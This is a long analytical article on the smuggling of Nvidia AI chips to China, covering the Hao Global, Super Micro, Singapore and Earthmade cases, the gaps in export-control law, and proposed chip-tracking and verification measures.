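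At Hao Global's average price, $50 million buys about 2,200 chips, enough for about 270 eight-chip servers. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like this are unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 chips or more that leading AI developers need. He thought that many chips could still matter to research institutes or military users, who generally run simulations on smaller clusters. Nvidia disputes that the Chinese military depends on its chips.

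The seizures described in the two complaints add up to roughly $38 million. The New Jersey goods included 91 H200 baseboards, 20 A100 baseboards (the A100 is the H100's predecessor) and 31 servers containing A100s. The 32 boards from Atlanta were worth about $5.9 million at the price of the January order. Agents also took 85 loose A100s worth $663,000 and a payment of $1 million, described below. The remaining $12 million or more of the seizure total must have come from chips or cash seized on occasions that the complaints do not describe.

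Hsu faces up to ten years in prison for smuggling and has agreed to cooperate, which could reduce his sentence. The court had set his sentencing for February 18, 2026, but The Wire China's March 1 article doesn't mention a sentence. At that point, Gong and Yuan were awaiting a jury trial in Houston, with Gong facing up to ten years and Yuan up to twenty.

On the day the case became public, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China. The announcement does not undo the charges. Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council staffer, told CyberScoop that prosecutors still have to enforce the law as it stood when the defendants acted.

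### Why the sale itself needed no license

Lenovo needed no license for its delivery in North Carolina to a Texas buyer, because the delivery was not an export, a re-export or an in-country transfer. The buyer's ownership makes no difference, since the headquarters test applies to the same three kinds of movement. A Chinese company's American subsidiary can buy H100s for use in Virginia without permission from BIS. The citizenship of the person collecting the chips does not matter either. The EAR treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, but they do not apply that rule to hardware.

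The license requirement therefore takes effect when the chips are shipped abroad, and the person who violates it is normally the one who ships them. General Prohibition Ten and the federal smuggling statute can also apply to conduct before the shipment. The smuggling statute covers people who buy or sell goods before export "knowing the same to be intended for exportation contrary to any law", as quoted in *Criminal Complaint* by BIS special agent Tyler Fox (2025). Under that wording, Hsu was already committing a crime when he bought the chips for a customer in Shenzhen, before any had left North Carolina. Lenovo, the seller in that transaction, committed a crime only if it knew what he was planning.

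Some of the alleged conspirators seem to have understood the advantage of a domestic sale. Yuan runs a Virginia company that belongs to a data center firm in Beijing. Fox alleges that after BIS detained the New Jersey goods, Yuan and his colleagues discussed presenting the Virginia company as the customer. One member of a group chat proposed listing the purpose of some of the goods on end-user papers as domestic use and spare stock for maintenance. The purchase would have been legal if that had been true. Fox also quotes a message from Yuan warning that the dates on the documents would not match and that the manipulation would be obvious.

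In the complaints, both agents cite § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) as the rule that chips need a license to go to China. The AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten that paragraph, and BIS had partly promised not to enforce it. A defense based on this would be weak, because chips like these had needed a license for China since October 2022 and BIS never suggested otherwise.

### Lenovo's reply

Lenovo told The Wire China that this was "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer that had falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Lenovo also said it runs a rigorous compliance program and had fully cooperated with the authorities. The Wire China found no indication in the court documents that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

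The reply describes the law correctly, but it fits the January order less well than the October one. By January, Hsu was telling Lenovo that the end user was in Thailand, so Lenovo had reason to expect that the chips it delivered in North Carolina would go abroad. Exporting them to a Thai company with no Chinese parent was legal then, so Hsu's claim did not put Lenovo on notice of a violation. It did give Lenovo cause to ask the questions an exporter would ask.

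Hao Global should have prompted some of those questions anyway. BIS's general red flags have long included a customer with little or no business background, and Hao Global had been inactive for a decade before it started ordering chips by the thousand. Its incorporation date, 2014, would have looked reassuring, but a visit to its office or a request for past accounts would have revealed more. BIS published its red flags for AI chips only in May 2025, as the scheme was collapsing, so it would be unfair to hold Lenovo to those.

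Lenovo asked who the end user was, and Hsu acknowledged in writing that regulated products had to stay in the United States unless the government licensed their export. Such assurances do little to stop a buyer who is willing to lie, though they can later help prosecutors prove that the buyer knew the rules and lied. How careful Lenovo was depends mostly on whether it contacted the American and Thai end users Hsu named, which The Wire China does not report.

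Another case suggests that a seller can catch this kind of cover story. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes a supplier preparing a compliance review of a large server order for a company in Thailand. The supplier noticed that the buyer had copied in someone from a Chinese company but nobody from the Thai one, and called this "odd". The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the Thai end user, and the sale did not go through.

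If Lenovo made no such effort, that alone would not make it liable. BIS would still have to show knowledge, not just carelessness.

### How agents found the warehouse

The scheme continued after the Atlanta detention, and the companies supplying Hsu with warehouse space kept working for another two and a half months. CyberScoop reports that the shipping information for the detained boards was incorrect and misclassified, but does not say whether this drew BIS to them.

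On May 10, 2025, agents received a tip about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. The Wire China could not establish who sent it, though Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told the publication that somebody had reported the scheme "out of the goodness of their heart". A representative of the logistics company that leased the warehouse told agents that it held 14 pallets and 26 more were on the way. Two days later, an undercover agent spent about an hour inside and asked a worker, in Mandarin, why he was changing the labels. The worker said it was for "export purposes" and did not want to discuss the details. Agents removed the goods on May 13.

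The owners thought the undercover agent had stolen the chips. According to Fox, a man connected to the Hong Kong company offered the agent $1 million to return them if inspectors could look at them first. Fox alleges that Yuan supplied the inspectors, at least four of them from his own company, and agreed to tell them not to say where the chips were going. The inspectors checked every box on May 27 while agents watched. The money arrived in a bank account the government had set up. When three trucks came for the chips the next morning, BIS detained the shipment.

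By then an employee of Yuan's company was helping the agents. He told them about the 85 A100s in the company's Virginia office and sent photographs of the boxes and later of the shipping papers.

### What the export filings could show

The government already held electronic filings for some of these exports. When agents searched them in May 2025, they found that a New York shipping company had been reporting exports of "adapters" since March 12. In each filing, it listed an air freight facility near Toronto's airport as the final destination, declared that the goods needed no license and left the classification field blank. The listed exporter's Colorado address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company.

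Together, these filings look suspicious. A freight company listed as the final destination is one of BIS's standard red flags. But adapters bound for Canada are an ordinary export, and agents had no reason to look up this shipper until the tip came, two months after its first filing.

An official who read the export filings closely still could not have learned what was in the boxes or where they went after Toronto, because the filer supplies the description, classification and destination, and the system records whatever the filer enters. Agents found the Hong Kong company's name in a separate document, a bill of lading (a carrier's receipt for cargo) that listed it as the recipient of 23 "Sandkyan" items. The journey inside the United States produced no export filing, and the orders sent to the warehouse usually gave only the number of pallets and their weight and size.

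The paperwork for the 85 A100s changed quickly. In early June it named a company in Germany as the buyer. After agents visited the warehouse holding the chips, new papers listed a different freight forwarder, a different description of the goods and a destination in Taiwan. BIS could connect the two sets of papers because it had followed the pallet from Virginia.

Filing false export information is a separate crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, and Hsu's second guilty plea appears to be for this offense. The charge is useful to prosecutors because they can prove that a description was false without proving every later step of the route. It does not help an official reviewing the filing while the goods are still at the airport.

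### What would reach a domestic sale

Some lawyers advise sellers to treat domestic sales like exports. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) advises companies to identify the end user even when the customer is American, and to consider asking for a signed end-use certificate. An honest buyer would have to fill out a form and perhaps wait a few days, but Hsu would have signed the certificate just as he signed the other paperwork.

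Checking buyers' answers would be more effective than just collecting them, but it would cost more. A seller with a $160 million order can afford to send someone to look at an office in Sugar Land, Texas. Even then, the buyer can stage what the visitor sees, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. The same visit would be a burden on a university lab buying a single eight-chip board for about $185,000, and small resellers would pass the cost on or stop serving such customers. A duty to verify would therefore make most sense above a certain order size. Smugglers could respond by splitting their orders among several front companies, so sellers would have to compare their orders with each other or report them to someone who could.

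BIS probably could not require licenses for domestic sales under its present powers, because the Export Control Reform Act, as Fox quotes it, covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. Congress could change that, but licensing would place a heavy burden on American companies, which are the largest buyers of these chips. Each cloud provider, startup and hospital would have to wait for an agency that already struggles with its workload. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, whose report CyberScoop cites, says BIS suffers from "chronic underresourcing" and notes that one shipment of high-end chips cost more than the bureau's annual enforcement budget.

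A milder law could require sellers to report large domestic sales without making them wait for approval. Honest buyers would get their chips on time but lose some commercial privacy. In the Hao Global case, BIS would have had a record of an unknown Texas company receiving hundreds of H100s in November 2024, three months before the Atlanta shipment, and could have asked to see the chips. The reports would help only if BIS staff had time to read them.

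Grunewald favors a bipartisan bill, introduced in Congress in 2025, that would give people more incentive to report export violations. He told The Wire China that BIS should ideally be able to reward whistleblowers, perhaps with a share of the penalty. This would put almost no burden on honest buyers. A fair number of people handled these chips as the shipments passed through New Jersey. One of the workers who relabeled them told agents that he had seen videos about the export restrictions and suspected the job "was not a good thing", O'Neill writes.

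## Super Micro servers: resale through a Southeast Asian company

Federal prosecutors in New York brought a case against three men connected with Super Micro, a California company that builds AI servers. Unlike in the Hao Global case, where an outside company lied to its supplier, the alleged lying began with a Super Micro co-founder who sat on the company's board.

Prosecutors unsealed the indictment on March 19, 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names three defendants: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors refer to Liaw and Chang's employer only as a US manufacturer, but Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S.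 Attorney's Office* (2026) confirmed the connection the same day and said the company is not a defendant.

Each man faced three conspiracy counts: violating the Export Control Reform Act, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and smuggling goods and defrauding the United States, which carry up to five years each. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Sun first pleaded not guilty too, but *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026, in a deal with prosecutors. The court will sentence him in September 2027. Chang was a fugitive in March and, according to Constantin, had still not appeared in court by October. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) reported in May that Chang had pleaded not guilty, which is hard to reconcile with either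 account.

Sun has therefore admitted helping to divert servers to China. His plea does not establish what Liaw or Chang knew. Unless another source is cited, the account below is what prosecutors allege.

### From purchase order to unmarked box

The servers moved in four steps:

1. Liaw and Chang, who worked with brokers serving customers in China, directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers from Super Micro in Company-1's name.
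2. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan.
3. The servers went from Taiwan to Company-1, elsewhere in Southeast Asia.
4. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.

The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and newer B200 chips, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment.

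Steps 2 and 3 would have needed no license if Company-1 had really been the end user. The headquarters test would not have required one either, since Company-1 has no reported Chinese parent. But if the men meant the servers for China all along, the first shipment was already an unlicensed export to China. The case against Liaw therefore depends on what he knew when the servers left the United States. Prosecutors say the men used encrypted messaging apps to discuss how many servers Company-1 should order and where in China to deliver them. If a jury sees those messages and believes Liaw took part in the discussions, the stops in Taiwan and Southeast Asia won't be a defense.

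### $2.5 billion bought, $510 million traced to China

Company-1 spent $2.5 billion on Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors put a value on the diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of US-assembled servers went to China. News reports often describe this as a $2.5 billion smuggling case, and some confuse the two amounts. AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*, for instance, describes $2.5 billion of technology as having been moved.

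The $510 million is a minimum for a short period, so the total was probably larger. Prosecutors allege that the men set up thousands of dummy servers to stand in for real ones that had already left. But prosecutors have not said that all $2.5 billion of equipment went to China, and some of it may have stayed in Southeast Asia.

At Hao Global's average price per chip, $510 million would buy about 22,000 chips. Complete servers and newer chips cost more, so the actual number was probably lower. At twice the price, it would be about 11,000.

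A licensing deadline may also have sped up the shipments. Until BIS shelved the AI Diffusion Rule on May 13, 2025, sellers expected to need a license for Southeast Asian buyers from May 15. Anyone using such a buyer as a front had a reason to move as many servers as possible before then. Bloomberg found that imports by the company it believes to be Company-1 rose steeply in April and May. Legitimate buyers had the same reason to hurry, so the increase alone is weak evidence of diversion.

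### Why four checks did not stop the shipments

Super Micro's compliance staff noticed Company-1 early. This customer brought in nearly $100 million of revenue in the quarter ending in June 2024 and was at one point Super Micro's 11th most profitable customer.

| Date | Check | What prosecutors say happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Super Micro audited Company-1 and paused shipments | Sales later resumed |
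| April 2025 | Super Micro paused shipments again | It lifted the hold quickly |
| August 2025 | Super Micro audited Company-1's warehouses | Auditors were shown dummy servers |
| December 2025 | US officials carried out a post-shipment verification | Sun and a broker prepared dummy servers for the visit |

Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds removed. Chang is also accused of helping Company-1's executives control what auditors could see, arranging for a "friendly" auditor, and helping produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data center space for its purchases. During the August visit, Company-1 paid for one auditor's off-site entertainment.

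An audit like this is supposed to check a customer's claims against evidence the customer can't easily fake. Here, those arranging the audit allegedly included the people it was meant to catch. A more diligent auditor would have helped only if someone outside the sales side had chosen the auditor and the inspection site.

The dummies were non-working copies of Super Micro's servers. Real servers in a warehouse are also boxed and switched off, so an auditor who counts boxes and reads labels may see no difference. Prosecutors say that before the December inspection, Sun and the broker used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

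BIS was already suspicious by then. Several days after the August audit, it had asked Super Micro to hold all shipments to Company-1, and the request was still in effect when prosecutors filed the indictment. The Justice Department does not explain what prompted the request. It describes the December staging as an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether the dummies fooled the officials. If they did, the deception was brief, because surveillance cameras had recorded Sun and the broker at work and the charges came three months later.

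A post-shipment verification can detect a diversion only after it has happened. The $510 million of servers had left at least six months before US officials visited the warehouse. The check can still stop the next order, and in this case BIS's request had done that in August.

Super Micro says it was deceived too. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said nobody at the company was involved except those named in the indictment. Liaw has left the company, and its independent directors have hired outside lawyers and forensic accountants to investigate. In August 2026, Super Micro said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. The company may still be liable, because Liaw was both an executive and a director, and BIS could attribute his knowledge to the company.

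### OBON and the missing data center

In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that Company-1 was OBON, a company in Bangkok, and that the Chinese internet company Alibaba was one of several end customers, citing people familiar with the matter. US authorities have not publicly accused either company of wrongdoing. Alibaba said that it had no business relationship with Super Micro or OBON and had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers. Bloomberg could not reach OBON. The phone number on its website was disconnected, and staff at its office building would not let a reporter in.

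OBON was not an obvious front company. In May 2024, it announced that it would put Nvidia servers in a small data center in Bangkok to launch Siam AI, which became Thailand's first official Nvidia cloud partner. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared at an event with Siam AI that December. Siam AI's chief executive, Ratanaphon Wongnapachant, had also run OBON, but he told Bloomberg that he left when he launched Siam AI and that Siam AI "is not involved in this". A person familiar with its operations said that OBON was one of several companies that supplied Siam AI with servers, which is one reason to think some of the $2.5 billion of equipment may have stayed in Thailand.

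If OBON is Company-1, the size of its data center should have worried its suppliers. At Hao Global's average price, $2.5 billion buys about 109,000 chips. If each chip used 700 watts, as an H100 does, they would draw 76 megawatts before cooling. At twice the price per chip, the money would buy half as many, which would still draw 38 megawatts. The only data center that Bloomberg links to OBON itself is the small one in Bangkok.

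This mismatch matters because Company-1 allegedly claimed to be the end user. If OBON had openly been buying for other companies, it wouldn't have needed a data center. The alleged false leases suggest that somebody at Super Micro had asked where the servers would go, or that the men expected to be asked.

Nvidia told Bloomberg that "our ecosystem partners must be committed to strict compliance at every level" and that its checks had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers, referring to a separate, failed scheme through Thailand. Nvidia didn't say in its reply whether it had compared OBON's purchases with OBON's data center capacity. Nvidia was one step removed from these sales because Super Micro sold the servers. But in a letter to Nvidia's board, published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators argued that chip companies may have to check more carefully when a sale carries a risk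 of diversion.

### BIS's May 2025 guidance, applied to this buyer

BIS published its guidance on preventing chip diversion on May 13, 2025, near the end of the weeks when prosecutors say $510 million of servers went to China. The guidance came too late to affect those sales, but Super Micro had it for the August audit. The table applies the guidance's main points to Company-1, assuming Bloomberg is right about OBON.

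| What BIS tells sellers to check | What is known about this buyer | Warning sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the customer receive advanced chips before October 2022? | Prosecutors date the Super Micro purchases from about 2024 | Yes, unless it had bought such chips elsewhere |
| Is the delivery address a law office or virtual office? | The servers went to warehouses | Not on this test, though it was odd for a supposed end user |
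| Who owns the customer? | Nobody has reported a Chinese parent | No |
| Does the data center have enough power, cooling and space? | It announced one small site; prosecutors allege false leases for more | Yes, unless the seller believed the leases |
| Is the data center 10 megawatts or larger? | The purchases imply several times that | Yes, a reason to look harder |
| Will the buyer use, hold or resell the chips? | It allegedly claimed to be the end user | No, because the answer was false |

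OBON passes the ownership check, and the last question depends entirely on the buyer's honesty. Checking data center capacity is much more useful because a landlord can confirm whether it has rented out a hall, and a utility can confirm whether it has connected 40 megawatts. Super Micro could have called the landlords named in the leases, but it is not known whether anyone did.

The other useful sign, which is not in the table, was that thousands of the servers were sitting in a warehouse in August, three months after the spring rush. Servers this expensive lose value every month, so a company that buys them to use will want to switch them on soon. A late data center could plausibly have explained the delay, but an auditor could have asked to see the building site.

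Even so, Super Micro was already doing much of what BIS recommends. It had audited the customer and stopped shipments twice before the August visit. These procedures produced warnings, but if prosecutors are right, senior employees helped explain them away. BIS's guidance is written for sellers that want to know the truth about their customers, so it offers little protection when the person in charge of the account wants to hide it.

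That is an argument for checks that do not depend on the seller or the buyer. Avellar and Grunewald compare several that they think could be in place within about a year. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also compares such checks.

### Physical inspection and video

An inspector visits the data center, checks the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, and compares them with the records. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective but slow and expensive, and would reserve it for risky exports. BIS has too few staff to do it everywhere, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that it accredit private auditors to share the work, although no accreditation system exists yet.

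Drawing on the Super Micro case, they also recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone who meets them against names submitted in advance, look for signs that someone has moved a label, and make sure that the equipment works. Testing the equipment would have exposed the dummy servers. This is easy in a data center, but in a warehouse an inspector would have to unpack servers and find enough electricity to start them, probably a few at a time.

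Inspectors also need to know what should be on site. BIS has records of what sellers shipped to a customer, but these don't show what the customer still has. Its general recordkeeping rules don't require inventory logs. BIS does require the logs from a small group of preapproved data centers, which also report twice a year, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending that requirement to others.

Auditors can inspect a data center by video instead of travelling to it. The data center can install fixed cameras, as nuclear inspectors do, or an employee can carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives directions. Avellar and Grunewald consider both methods moderately effective. They give no price but expect video to cost less than a visit.

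They worry most about a fake feed, since AI can now generate convincing video in real time. They recommend cameras that cryptographically prove which device took the footage, and unexpected requests, such as asking an employee to hold up a code or open a particular rack. These measures establish that the video is live and comes from the right camera, but would not expose a well-made dummy server in a real warehouse. To detect one, the auditor would have to ask the employee to open the server and show it running.

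### Random return requests

BIS could instead pick chips at random by serial number and order the owner to ship them for inspection. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship each chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would check it and send it back. A missing or late chip would trigger an investigation.

A small sample can catch a large diversion. If a share *f* of a buyer's chips is missing and BIS asks for *n* of them, then:

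chance of requesting at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a fifth of Company-1's chips had gone to China, roughly the ratio of $510 million to $2.5 billion, a request for 10 chips would have had an 89 percent chance of including a missing one. A request for 20 would have had a 99 percent chance. If only 1 percent of the chips were missing, BIS would have to request about 300 for a 95 percent chance of including a missing one.

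Removing a chip from a working server is a nuisance, but data centers already do it when chips fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. BIS could also lend owners a spare. The government would bear the larger burden, because it would need a registry of every chip and its owner, plus secure storage and trained staff at its posts abroad. To limit that burden, the program could start in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

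Avellar and Grunewald rate random returns as highly effective, but CSET found mail-in inspections not secure enough, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner's interview with CSET's Jacob Feldgoise. One reason for doubt is that an owner could send a different chip with the right serial number, a risk Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge. The Super Micro allegations suggest that the risk is real. Staff could counter it by powering up the chip and checking its internal cryptographic key rather than reading the label. The 48-hour deadline may also be too long for Bangkok, which is only a few hours by air from southern China.

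### Estimating location from signal delay

The fourth method uses the speed of light. A "landmark" server at a known location sends a message to the chip. The chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay puts a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = (signal speed × round-trip time) ÷ 2

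Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for up to 100 kilometers of distance.

If a chip that is supposed to be near a landmark in Bangkok replies to it in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometers and cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 1,700 kilometers away. A reply from Shenzhen over fiber would take at least 17 milliseconds. But a reply that takes 25 milliseconds doesn't show that the chip is in China, because it could be in Bangkok on a slow connection. The method can confirm that a chip is near the landmark but can't prove that it has been moved, so somebody still has to investigate the slow replies.

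Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that the location verification method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Thailand from China, but not to show which of two companies in Bangkok has the chip. A transfer between companies in the same country could therefore go unnoticed.

Signal delay is cost-effective. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. The highest annual figure is about 2.5 percent of the value of the servers that prosecutors say went to China in those few weeks of 2025. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay. CSET recommends using signal delay to generate leads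 and inspections to follow them up.

The method can be cheated if the system has to tolerate slow replies. Even honest replies take longer when networks are busy, so the operator must set a time limit with enough slack for most of them to meet it. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, calculate that each millisecond of slack lets a chip be about 100 kilometers farther away than it appears. In their simulation of ordinary 5G mobile service, the slack was about 39 milliseconds, or nearly 4,000 kilometers. They propose building a radio into the chip package and using a faster type of 5G, which reduced the slack to 2.6 milliseconds. So far they have tested this only in simulation, and it would not help with chips already sold. Adding landmark servers near high-risk countries would be a quicker improvement.

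The secret key is another weak point. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key, which would let another device answer in the chip's place. They suggest recognizing each chip by small physical differences in its hardware. In small tests, their prototype identified chips correctly up to 100 percent of the time.

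For a buyer like Company-1, though, the most serious limitation is that a chip can reply only when it is switched on and connected to a network. Boxed servers send no reply whether they are real, fake or in another country, and Company-1's servers were supposedly in a warehouse. Signal delay would have caught this scheme only if someone had treated months without a reply as a warning sign. That would happen under a rule that buyers must connect their chips within, say, 90 days of delivery, with extensions for data centers that can show they are running late.

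### Nvidia's tracking tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where its chips are, began as an optional service. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power, to use the software if they are outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia also plans to inspect equipment at customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia has not announced a start date or penalties for customers that refuse.

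TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on each server collects data and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. On Blackwell chips, such as the B200, and the later Vera Rubin generation, the program can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. It cannot do this on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, two of the three chips named in the Super Micro case. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that a server's operator can switch such a program off.

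The requirement may also miss the most important buyers. Company-1 allegedly bought servers to ship them onward, and a company that never rents out computing power is not a neocloud, even if it tells its supplier that it is. CSET would prefer that a third party certified by BIS run the tracking servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia earns money from the customers it would be checking, as Super Micro did from its own customers.

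Congress may soon require some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed by December 4 to attach it to the annual defense bill. Neither chamber had passed the final version by then, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

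The chip industry's main objection, that tracking may not be feasible, has weakened. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a separate objection, arguing that a mandatory tracking feature could give attackers a way into the systems that use the chips. Supporters reply, in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*,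 that signal delay reveals neither a chip's exact location nor the data it is processing. This addresses privacy better than security, since any new software can have flaws.

The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism, and some options are much stronger than others. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the committee's version would accept "periodic on-site audits or inventories" and does not require them to be random or at short notice. Company-1 allegedly had time to prepare for both its August audit and its December inspection. If the department accepts scheduled inventories alone, a similar buyer could satisfy the law with a warehouse of dummy servers. The department would have up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement.

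## Shipments through Singapore, Malaysia and other third countries

Prosecutors in the United States and Singapore have described arrangements much like the one in the Super Micro case, involving other companies. A seller ships servers to a country for which BIS requires no license, and someone there sends them on. Transshipment, the movement of goods through an intermediate country, is mostly ordinary business, so a shipment of servers passing through Kuala Lumpur doesn't stand out.

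### Singapore's fraud case against server buyers

In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs service carried out raids after media reports that middlemen there were moving Nvidia chips to China, as lawyers recount in Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*. The authorities arrested two Singaporeans, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, and a Chinese national, Li Ming. The next month, prosecutors told a court that the case involved US$390 million in transactions, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). The prosecutors accuse Singapore companies of fraudulently supplying servers to Malaysia.

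Wei ran Aperia International, a technology company, and Woon was its head of sales. In April 2026 prosecutors also charged its chief financial officer, Jenny Lim. The investigation covers 22 people and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). The police force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) has the fullest list of charges. Between November 2023 and February 2025, the three Aperia officers allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus, falsely, that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers. Li controlled a separate company, Luxuriate Your Life, and allegedly told Super Micro, falsely, that this company would keep its servers and lease them to other firms.

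The main charge is fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as the main US export offense. Prosecutors have to prove that someone dishonestly made a false statement to a supplier. They do not have to prove that the servers reached China or that reselling them broke a US rule. One alleged lie was an assurance that the servers would go only to the authorized ultimate consignee, according to Singapore Law Watch's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*.

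Singapore's law is stronger than the EAR in that a false assurance to a supplier can be the whole crime. In the Hao Global case in the US, Alan Hsu's written assurances to Lenovo were only supporting evidence. Under the EAR at the time, an Aperia company could have resold servers without a license to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent. If the Malaysian company then sent them to China, US prosecutors would have had to show that Aperia knew it would. Singapore's law is weaker against a reseller who is open about being a reseller, or who buys from a supplier that never asks for assurances.

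Little is public about where the servers went after Malaysia. Singapore's home affairs minister said in March 2025 that the servers might contain Nvidia chips, according to The Standard's *Singapore case against three on AI chip fraud charges adjourned*. Local media have linked the case to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, but the police do not mention China in either of their 2026 statements.

The police have barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million and allege that Wei put about S$38 million of criminal proceeds into it. The S$38 million is about 7 percent of the S$519 million (US$390 million) at issue in the case, which gives a rough idea of what a middleman can earn. Prosecutors were still adding charges in July 2026, seventeen months after the arrests.

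### Three American sellers

On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, near Los Angeles. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes a three-count indictment over servers that he allegedly sent to China. According to CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers*, the shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, and Lui faces up to 50 years in prison.

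Prosecutors allege that in January 2024, Lui told an associate by email that a Malaysian transshipment company wanted 70 servers. He included a form indicating that the company understood the US ban on sending them to restricted destinations, according to STL.News' *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme* (2026). Later that month, they say, he ordered 27 of the servers, which contained H100s, from a US manufacturer for about $7.6 million. A packing list shows them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterward, an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

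If that email is genuine, someone in the Malaysian government was told, more than two years before the arrest, where these servers went. The newspaper does not report why anyone sent it or what the official did.

The order works out to $282,000 per server. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,060 servers with eight chips each, or about 8,500 chips. Lui is also accused of exporting the older and cheaper A100, so the number of chips could be higher.

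Between January and October 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia, the country listed on the shipping papers. The US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes at least 21 shipments by ALX Solutions, another company near Los Angeles, to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but none of them paid ALX for the goods. The payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China instead, including $1 million from a single Chinese company in January 2024. Investigators found this by comparing export records with business records. They then searched ALX's office and seized the owners' phones, which contained messages about sending chips to China through Malaysia.

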